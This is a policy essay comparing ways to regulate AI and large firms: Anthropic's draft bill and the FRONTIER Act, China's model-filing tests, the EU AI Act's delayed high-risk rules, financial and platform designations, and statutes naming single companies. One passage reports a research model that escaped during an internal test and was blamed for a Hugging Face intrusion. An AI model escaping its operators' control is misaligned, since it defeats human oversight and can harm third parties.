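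The advocates also objected to how hard it would be to block a model under the draft. Its damage thresholds, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, are close to the FRONTIER Act's. But Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before stopping a release, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

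Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement and argues that officials should be able to take a model down first and debate the decision afterward, because some AI disasters would be permanent. The export controls in June gave Anthropic good reason to worry about abuse, but it also had a commercial interest in making such orders harder to obtain.

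Accounts differ somewhat on how much the draft would change. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it would leave export controls and the government's other national security powers in place.

Cimino promised to revise the wording on preemption, so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds and was open to discussing the blocking power. He didn't promise to license the evaluators or raise the compute threshold.

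The Anthropic draft would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act and leave evaluators' methods and qualifications much less defined, as one would expect if wider reach makes detail harder. But the law would cover Anthropic itself, which may have wanted weaker evaluators and a slower blocking process whatever the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would not have prevented Anthropic from proposing licenses, since Commerce would be licensing the evaluators rather than the developers.

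### Both texts in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to consider amendments in September and, after the Hugging Face intrusion, hoped to add language on containing models. By early December there was no public sign that either committee had acted.

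Anthropic's text was still a draft, and no revised version appears to be public. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI legislation on November 30 and warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

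## Detailed rules for a whole class: China's model filing and the EU's high-risk rules

The FRONTIER Act would reserve its most intensive review for a handful of developers. China has already put more than 1,200 AI services through detailed tests, regardless of the size of the company. The EU has written detailed duties for a similarly broad class, including AI used in hiring and medical care. China's rules have worked for several years, at least for the kind of harm they target, which suggests that detailed duties don't always require narrow reach. But the EU has postponed its rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

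### The filing a Chinese service must complete

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

Most of the duties in the measures are broad. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", take "effective measures" against discrimination and respect intellectual property. But Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't define that phrase. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), officials in practice apply the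 filing duty to all public-facing AI services.

The filing requirement looked like a formality on paper, because the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 cites, let companies file up to ten working days after launch. But regulators built a second, much tougher process for generative AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, describes this process based on what Chinese lawyers said in the spring of 2024. A company first completes the ordinary algorithm registration. For a public product, it then submits a self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts so that provincial officials, or agencies working for them, can try the model before launch. If the testers don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and they test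 it again. No company formally fails, but some can repeat this cycle for a long time.

Scholars disagreed about whether the filing process amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many companies only had to register, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's account, at least for public chatbots, although the lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and the procedure kept changing. Filing has since become faster in some places. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that filing there took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

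### What the tests measure

The detail came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, less than eight months after the government issued the measures. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out how companies should assess their services, either themselves or through a third party. Three responsible people at the company, including its legal representative, had to sign an in-house assessment. A national standard with the same title, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has applied since November 1, 2025, and keeps most of the earlier document's numbers.

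Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates socialist values, including pornography and inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

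| What the company checks | Size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | At least 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% free of all 31 risks |
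| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The company writes the questions itself. Its main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It should update the bank at least once a month.

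The last test stops a company from passing with a model that avoids politics. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, so the model must discuss these subjects while staying within the limits on what it may say about them.

These are some of the most exact tests in any AI rule, and an engineer can run them without guessing what the regulator meant. But the pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. A risk with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 makes up 1% of it, so a model could get all 20 wrong and still pass easily. A company could also write easy questions, which may be why officials ask to see the questions and test the model themselves.

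### Exact numbers on paper, discretion in practice

The 2025 standard is looser than its predecessor in a few places. In 2024, TC260 told companies to act against a user who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in one day. Under the 2025 text, each company sets its own limit. The State Administration for Market Regulation kept the 90% pass mark in the main text but put the size of the question banks and the refusal rates in an appendix "for reference". The standard is formally a recommendation, although *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* describes it as a de facto benchmark for filing a large model.

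Officials can also demand more than the published text requires. In July 2024, regulators were requiring companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. That was 10 to 35 times the written minimum. A company that had read only the standard would have badly underestimated the work, so the rule was less transparent in Diver's sense than it appeared from its specific numbers. Officials may have used those numbers partly as a floor from which to negotiate.

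### From 190 services to 1,245

By August 2024, companies had successfully filed 190 models. The total reached 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official count is 1,245 services as of October 31, 2026, including 133 added in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

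Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a filed model directly, for example by sending it users' questions through a programming interface. The companies behind these applications don't go through the national filing, because the model they use has already been filed. A class-wide rule can therefore have tiers. In China, the company that files the model does most of the testing, and many of the companies that use it only register.

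Filing doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards, and some services never file. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign. That is over six times the number of filed and registered services combined. The products may have broken rules other than the filing duty, but many companies apparently ignored at least some rules.

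### Why China could test so many services

A company that needs approval before launch has a strong reason to cooperate, because it earns nothing from the public product while it waits. Regulators elsewhere have less leverage. In the EU, for example, a company can release a model before the AI Office has read its safety report, so it loses no revenue if the review is slow. China's approval requirement also puts the burden of supplying missing information on the company, because officials can leave the filing open until they get it.

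Provincial offices share the work. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Beijing had completed 325 filings by October 28, 2026, which is about a quarter of the national total. But one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the national regulator struggled to keep up and was considering a full review only for a smaller number of high-risk models.

It helps that the tests take little time or specialist expertise to run. The three manual checks require reviewing at least 1,600 of a model's answers. At three minutes per answer, a figure chosen for illustration, one person would need 80 hours, or two working weeks. The reviewer needs to know the rules on content but doesn't need specialist scientific training, such as a PhD in virology. By contrast, the EU code of practice suggests 20 business days for a team of specialists to evaluate a model for severe risks. With about 66 new filings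 a month, the time saved by using a standard test also soon exceeds the time spent writing it, as Kaplow's reasoning predicts.

Companies also have little power to refuse. Under the measures, officials can suspend a service that doesn't correct its violations and arrange to block a foreign one. But Chinese companies had some influence over the rules. The final measures were more lenient than the first draft, and Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax are among the organizations that drafted the 2025 standard. The large firms that helped choose the tests may well have chosen ones they could pass.

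Political power let China's government require every public AI service to pass tests before launch, but how exact those tests could be depended more on what they measure. Officials already had long lists of prohibited content from regulating the internet, and anyone who knows the lists can compare an answer with them.

### Political content more than catastrophe

None of the 31 risks is about a model that helps build a biological weapon, hacks a power station or escapes its operators' control. Officials could classify weapons instructions as endangering national security or as content prohibited by other laws, and might reject a model that gave such instructions. But the tests sample a model's answers to ordinary questions and don't require a company to find out what the model can do. A serious test for dangerous abilities has to try hard to draw them out.

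A 90% pass mark also suits only harms that a society can tolerate in small numbers, such as biased answers. A chatbot that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon to one in ten people who asked could contribute to a disaster.

The 2024 document did mention such dangers. In one sentence, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test, number or deadline to this warning, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent.

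Chinese officials have since written more about severe risks, but in documents that impose few firm duties. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) describes version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2025) as perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training takes in knowledge useful for weapons. The framework proposes excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, and it discusses the loss of human control over advanced AI. It also lists AI agents among the risks to be governed, but as of October 2026 it had not led to any instrument for them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

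More recent texts follow the same pattern. Draft guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications listed the weakening of human control among five main kinds of risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) explains that the version TC260 published on May 19, 2026, sets out principles and creates no new rules. The same committee's rules on political speech are exact to the percentage point, while its guidance on losing control of AI is general. Both cover the same broad class, so breadth can't explain the difference. Officials have decades of practice in policing speech and very little in measuring loss of control, and they may also care more about speech.

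*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing assessments and monitoring could be extended to more severe threats. The filing requirement is useful because it lets officials examine a model before its release, which no US law does. But if each in-depth evaluation took four people three months, the illustrative figure used earlier for the AI Office, China would need about 800 evaluators to cover every new service at the pace of September and October. It would probably have to pick out a few models for closer study. TC260 is already drafting a standard for grading AI applications by security risk, which China Briefing describes as covering physical safety and ethical harms as well as cybersecurity. Officials could use such grades to decide which models to study.

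The exemption for models that a company doesn't offer to the public would remain, so a research model that escaped during an internal test, like the one OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face intrusion, would not have needed to go through the filing.

### The EU's duties for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI according to its use, with no threshold for compute or revenue. One group of high-risk systems is used for sensitive purposes such as sorting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit, and policing. The other group serves as safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. A start-up with ten employees can therefore have the same basic duties as Google if both sell AI hiring software.

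Article 8 requires these systems to comply with Articles 9 to 15, taking into account their purpose and the state of the art. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 10), write technical documentation before the system goes on sale (Article 11), and build the system to keep automatic logs (Article 12). It must also give clear instructions to the organizations that use the system (Article 13), design it so that people can oversee and stop it (Article 14), and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

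These articles cover many subjects but contain few exact tests. One of the few requires at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, though this rule has exceptions. The Act doesn't specify how often a hiring tool may reject a good candidate, or how closely its training data must resemble the people who apply. Article 15 doesn't set a level of accuracy, whereas China's standard has a number for almost everything it tests.

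Legislators left this detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company doesn't have to follow them, but one that does is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Standards suit a broad class because experts can work out what a general duty means in their own field. Companies were supposed to have the standards before the duties began.

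### Standards that were not ready

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) warned that implementation problems could jeopardize this timetable. Companies still lacked the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the guidance and the compliance tools they needed to prepare. Member states were also late in designating the national authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess systems before sale.

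The European Commission proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. This would have spared companies from having to comply before they were told how, but it would also have let slow standards bodies delay the law. Under the amending law that Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026, the rules for certain high-risk systems start in December 2027 and those for systems in regulated products in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These dates are 16 months and a year later than the original ones, respectively.

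The Commission's proposal would also have lightened some duties. It would have extended the simpler documentation already allowed for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and dropped a plan to prescribe a common format for monitoring AI systems after sale. It would have replaced companies' duty to make their staff AI-literate with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy, partly because the original duty was "unspecified". The Commission estimated that the whole package could save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. The proposal combined more exemptions for firms with less prescribed detail, much as California's legislators narrowed and weakened SB 53 in the same amendments.

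### What many firms can be asked to do

The EU did start some class-wide duties on August 2, 2026. Xinhua reports that chatbots must now tell people they are talking to a machine, and that AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a clear label and a machine-readable mark. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Two very different governments have thus imposed the same fairly exact duty on a huge number of firms. A label means the same thing on a large company's product as on a student's, costs little to add, and can be checked in a moment.

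China's tests are more ambitious than a label, but they can still use the same list of risks and pass marks for every company, and a wrong answer is still fairly easy to recognize. The systems covered by the EU's high-risk duties can't all share the same tests, and their failures are harder to recognize. A hospital scanner and a program that sorts job applications both need to be accurate, but missed tumors and overlooked candidates have to be measured differently, and someone has to decide how many of each are acceptable.

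Tests that are cheap individually can still be expensive together. Agencies in China now coach companies for the filing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. A large company can spread that expense over many products, while a small one may find it easier to build on someone else's filed model. Coaching for known tests may also raise a model's score more than it improves the model. In an introduction to its English translation of the 2025 standard, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, doubts that officials can enforce the State Administration for Market Regulation's stricter measures when companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

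China's filing rules do the most harm to users, who get models trained to avoid political dissent. A democratic government could use the same test format, with a question bank, a random sample and a pass mark, but write different questions. Those questions would have to test for harms that people across the industry could recognize from a model's answers, and few catastrophic risks can be recognized that way.

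### Breadth, science or politics

The EU's preparations were probably late because the rules are so broad. The same few articles have to fit many industries, and every member state needs its own authorities. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it was planning a dozen sets of guidelines, most of them on the high-risk rules, including some on how the Act fits with laws on data protection, machinery and cybersecurity. The code of practice for general-purpose models, whose safety chapter was meant for only a few providers, was just ten weeks late. The comparison supports a tradeoff between specificity and reach, but breadth isn't the only difference between the two cases. A small group of experts led the drafting of the code, while standards bodies have to build consensus among many industries and countries, which takes longer whatever the subject.

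Immature science explains less of the delay. Researchers still disagree about how to measure bias or robustness, so standards for them are hard to write. But the duties to keep logs and write instruction manuals were also delayed, and engineers have done both for decades. Naming the office that will enforce a law doesn't depend on scientific progress either.

Delaying the EU's high-risk rules was a political choice, because legislators could have started the simpler duties on time and postponed only those that depended on missing standards. The Commission presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut regulatory burdens and make Europe more competitive, after consultations in which many businesses asked for simpler rules. China, by contrast, began filing before it had a finished standard. As one Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow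 later." The first companies to file had to discover the requirements by trial and error. European companies could have challenged fines based on such unclear duties in court, so EU legislators had a better reason to wait than China did.

The standards bodies now have until December 2027 to finish the first set. If they miss that date too, companies will have to decide for themselves what level of accuracy is "appropriate", or legislators will have to postpone the rules again.

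## Designating or naming single companies: banks, digital platforms and TikTok

A regulator that can't write detailed rules for a whole industry might do better to choose a few firms and write rules for them. The European Commission can designate single AI models, but appears not to have used this power below its computing threshold. Regulators of finance and digital platforms have designated firms for longer, and the US Congress has sometimes gone further by naming companies in statutes. These cases have about the narrowest reach possible, so detailed duties should be easiest to write for them.

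### Four financial firms under special supervision

Several firms whose troubles spread panic in 2008, including the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers, were not commercial banks and escaped most of the supervision that those banks faced. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Federal Reserve must then set stricter standards for the company's capital, ready cash and risk management.

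The Council must find that the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. Congress listed ten factors to consider, such as how much the company borrows and how closely other regulators already watch it, but gave no cutoffs or weights. It set a general standard for choosing firms and left the Federal Reserve to write their duties later.

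The Council designated only four companies. Kress, in *The Last SIFI*, traces how each one got out. (A SIFI is a systemically important financial institution.)

| Company | Designated | Released | Change in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016, by the Council | Cut its assets by more than half |
| AIG | 2013 | 2017, by the Council | Shrank by about 10% |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016, by a court | Later spun off nearly 20% of its business |
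| Prudential | 2013 | October 2018, by the Council | Grew by 17% |

MetLife's case shows how much work one designation can take. The Council told the insurer in July 2013 that it was under review, after two stages of analysis that it had kept secret even from MetLife. Its staff then met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. The Council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife in December 2014, 17 months after the first notice.

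All this gave MetLife very little to comply with, because the Federal Reserve had not yet set any specific standards for it. The Federal Reserve had only four firms to write for, yet the standards it proposed for the three insurers in June 2016 were still unfinished when the Council released the last insurer. It wrote a separate order for the fourth firm, GE Capital, in July 2015, two years after the designation. Some of the duties in that order were due to start in January 2018, 18 months after GE Capital's designation ended.

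### Why MetLife won in court

MetLife sued in January 2015. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer agreed that the company was eligible for designation but overturned the designation as "arbitrary and capricious", the usual US legal test for unreasonable agency action.

Much of the ruling concerned guidance that the Council had published in 2012, which sorted the ten factors into six categories. Three categories, including size, measured how far a company's troubles would spread. The other three, including borrowing and existing regulation, measured how vulnerable the company was to getting into trouble. For MetLife, the Council used all six to measure how trouble would spread and assumed that the company would get into trouble. Agencies may change their policies if they explain why, but the Council gave no explanation because it insisted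 that it had changed nothing.

The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. Collyer found that the Council had added up what others had at stake in MetLife without estimating what they would lose. For example, the Council noted that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of security backed by MetLife "could sustain losses". It refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its total, arguing that investors who seized and sold the collateral would push down prices elsewhere. This effect may be real, but the Council didn't calculate its size either.

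Collyer also objected that the Council had deliberately ignored the cost to MetLife. The company had argued that billions of dollars in new regulatory costs could weaken it and so increase the risk that designation was supposed to reduce.

The Council reasonably argued that requiring an estimate of the likelihood of distress would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Few analysts would have given AIG a high chance of collapse in 2006. An official who wanted to designate an AI developer because of catastrophic risk would have the same difficulty estimating likelihood. Under Collyer's reasoning, though, an agency that has promised to consider likelihood can't drop the question without saying so. Specific guidance therefore constrains the regulator as well as the company, and gives the company more grounds to sue.

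The ruling allowed the Council to try again, and Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) suggested that it might do so with an assessment of MetLife's vulnerability, an estimate of the damage and a comparison of costs and benefits. The government appealed instead, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right.

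### GE Capital shrank and Prudential waited

GE Capital got out of its designation by changing its business. When the Council designated it, it was the largest US borrower in commercial paper, a kind of short-term loan from investors, with $43 billion outstanding. Its failure could have caused losses at money market funds that held its paper and set off a run. It also financed about 57 million American consumers.

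By 2016, GE Capital had sold more than half its assets, stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses, and moved away from short-term borrowing. It applied for release the day after Collyer's order. In June, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) concluded that the company had become a much less significant part of the financial system. Jack Lew, then Treasury Secretary, said in a U.S. Treasury statement that the release proved designation was "a two-way process".

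Designation probably contributed to GE's sales, even before most of the detailed duties began. The prospect of unknown and possibly expensive requirements gave GE a reason to reduce the risk on its own initiative. GE had also decided that large finance companies of this type no longer earned enough. The evidence is weaker for AIG, which had done most of its restructuring before its designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*

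Prudential did much less to earn its release. Between its designation and October 2018, its use of derivatives rose by 37% and one type of short-term borrowing by 45%. Kress argues that the Council broke its own procedures, which required it to focus on material changes in the company or its markets. In his view, officials appointed under Trump simply disagreed with their predecessors about how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis. Kress is right that the Council's assessment of Prudential changed more than the company itself, but the Congressional Research Service gives a less one-sided account, reporting that the Council also cited lower borrowing relative to Prudential's capital, smaller links with the largest banks, and changes in state insurance regulation.

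The release left no non-bank under designation, and by the middle of 2026 the Council had not chosen another. Its designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), written by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024 because nobody had picked a company for it to consider. The inspectors suggested changing the committee's charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review. Other committees continued to monitor financial risks, and the agencies involved told the inspectors that this was enough.

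For banks, Congress used a threshold instead. Since 2018, any bank with more than $250 billion in assets has automatically come under stricter standards. The Congressional Research Service counted 13 non-banks above that size around the time of Prudential's release, ten of them insurers. Non-banks may deserve lighter treatment, since customers can't withdraw money from most insurance policies as they can from a bank account. But officials have to change a rule to exempt a large bank from the stricter standards, while a large non-bank stays exempt unless they designate it.

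In March 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose making designation harder. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would require the Council to first address risky activities across the industry and turn to a single firm only if that fails. The Council would also have to estimate how likely the firm is to become distressed and show that the benefits of designation justify the costs. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, notes that the proposal would largely restore the Council's 2019 guidance. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of a July meeting said the Council was still working on a final version.

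### One list for every gatekeeper

The EU's Digital Markets Act shows that designation can go much faster. The Act tries to keep the largest digital platforms from abusing their position as "gatekeepers" between businesses and customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes a set of numerical tests:

- It had at least €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
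- It offers the same core service, such as a search engine or an app store, in at least three EU countries.
- That service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

A company that meets the thresholds must report this to the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The first companies had to report by July 3, 2023. On September 6, the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Their duties became binding on March 7, 2024, about eight months after the reporting deadline.

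The Commission could move this quickly partly because legislators had already written the duties into the Act, as a single list for all gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above a rival's in search results, or combine a user's data from different services without consent. Many of these duties grew out of competition cases that officials had spent years fighting, so the eight months don't include much of the work behind them.

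The presumption also makes the company argue why it should not be designated. Apple and Microsoft persuaded the Commission to leave out iMessage, Bing and two other services that passed the tests. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, had to explain why its size and number of users did not make it a gatekeeper, whereas MetLife could dispute the Council's predictions about a crisis. ByteDance argued in court that it was a challenger to established platforms, but the EU's General Court rejected the argument in July 2024.

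The Commission can also designate a service that fails the numerical tests, after an investigation. It designated iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets, which had slightly too few users to qualify but far more business customers than required. The investigation ran from September 2023 to April 2024, and Apple then had six months to comply. Designation by judgment took nearly 14 months to produce binding duties, compared with eight for designation by numbers under the same law, with the same regulator and company.

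A single list of duties fits some companies better than others. The duty to let rivals' devices work with a phone as well as the gatekeeper's own devices do is clear in principle, but it doesn't specify which features Apple must open or when. In September 2024, the Commission opened proceedings to settle this. Six months later, it issued decisions that set dates for individual features, such as showing iPhone notifications on another company's watch. The Commission could be this specific because it was dealing with only one company's products, but doing so took the extra six months and a great deal of technical work.

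### A rulebook for each firm in Britain

Britain made this kind of tailoring its normal method. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have global turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion, but meeting this threshold creates no presumption that it qualifies. The CMA must first investigate and find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. It can then impose conduct requirements, which it writes for that company and must justify as proportionate.

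| | EU Digital Markets Act, first six gatekeepers | UK strategic market status, Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Case opens | July 3, 2023 (deadline for companies to report) | January 14, 2025 |
| Designation | September 6, 2023 | October 10, 2025 |
| Duties | One list in the Act | Requirements written for Google |
| First binding duties | March 7, 2024 | None by January 28, 2026, when the CMA published drafts |
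| Time | About 8 months | Over 12 months |

The CMA's drafts covered issues that a general law would probably have missed. One draft would let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI-written search summaries without disappearing from its ordinary results. A legislature listing duties for all platforms in 2022 could hardly have anticipated this, because Google had not yet launched the summaries. A regulator can adapt tailored rules as a product changes, but the company has no duties while the regulator is still writing them.

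A regulator with only two or three firms works out its rules case by case, as Kaplow's cost comparison predicts. But a year's delay is a long time in AI. DeepMind and OpenAI both released successors to their models between the CMA opening its Google case and publishing the first drafts of its rules.

### Chatbots under the platform laws

By early 2026, the Commission had not designated an AI chatbot under either of its platform laws. The Digital Markets Act covers "virtual assistants", but the Commission had not designated any company for providing one.

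The other law, the Digital Services Act, deals with harmful content and other social risks on online platforms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) explains that the law's strictest tier covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess four groups of risk, including illegal content and effects on elections, and pay for an independent audit every year. The EU has required outside audits of a couple of dozen large services since 2023, well before Illinois required them of AI developers.

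OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. The Commission said it was assessing whether to designate it. ChatGPT clearly had enough users, but it was hard to classify because it searches the web for only some of its answers. Officials had to decide whether it was a search engine and, if so, whether the duties covered the whole product or only its searches. The CMA faced the same problem in Britain. It included Google's AI search summaries in its designation but left out the Gemini chatbot, and said it would keep that decision under review.

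Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly for the reason Röttger and colleagues gave for counting a model's users. But the four groups of risk in the Digital Services Act suit social media better than frontier AI. They don't expressly include loss of control or help with biological weapons, so a company could pass its yearly audit without testing for either.

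### Britain's unwritten AI law

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, the new Labour government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill he expected to introduce the next year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the AI Safety Institute more independence.

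Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (July 2025) that the government had yet to keep its promise, and by November 2026 there was still no bill. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

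The plan had almost everything that should make detailed duties easy to write. It would have covered only a few rich companies, and the government already had an expert institute that tested their models. Several companies had agreed to such tests in principle. Yet the government produced no duties at all, detailed or vague. One likely reason is that most of these companies are American, and ministers wanted their investment and good relations with Washington. A narrow law can be harder to pass when the few firms it covers matter a lot to the economy.

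Ritchie and colleagues don't think such a law should be very specific. They propose a flexible regulator that would supervise the most advanced developers under general principles. They are another example of experts who favor narrow reach without detailed rules, but their view isn't independent, because Anderljung had recommended much the same approach in his earlier work with Schuett.

### When a law may name its target

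A government that wants to act quickly could name a company in the statute instead of designating it. The US Constitution limits this by forbidding bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. The English Parliament once used them to execute or exile its enemies.

A law can name someone without being a bill of attainder. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that named Richard Nixon and took control of his presidential papers. The Court called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because he was the only recent president whose papers were in danger of destruction. Courts decide whether a law is a punishment by asking whether its burden resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the legislators intended to punish.

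Consolidated Edison won such a case in 2002, on facts close to a safety dispute. After a leak shut down the company's nuclear reactor at Indian Point, New York's legislature barred it from passing the costs of the shutdown on to customers. The statute declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care. A federal appeals court struck down the statute because the legislature had judged the company guilty of past misconduct and made it pay.

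Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, made a similar argument and lost. In 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE, and from doing business with contractors that relied on it. A federal judge in Texas ruled in 2020 that this was not punishment, because Congress was protecting government networks from possible Chinese interference and Huawei could still sell to everyone else in America.

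The TikTok law put much heavier pressure on its target. Congress passed it in April 2024, out of concern that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app running would face fines of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for about 170 million American users.

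ByteDance argued that the law was a bill of attainder, among other objections. In December 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument, reasoning that Congress wanted to prevent future harm and that ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but ruled only on the free speech challenge. It accepted that TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently from other apps.

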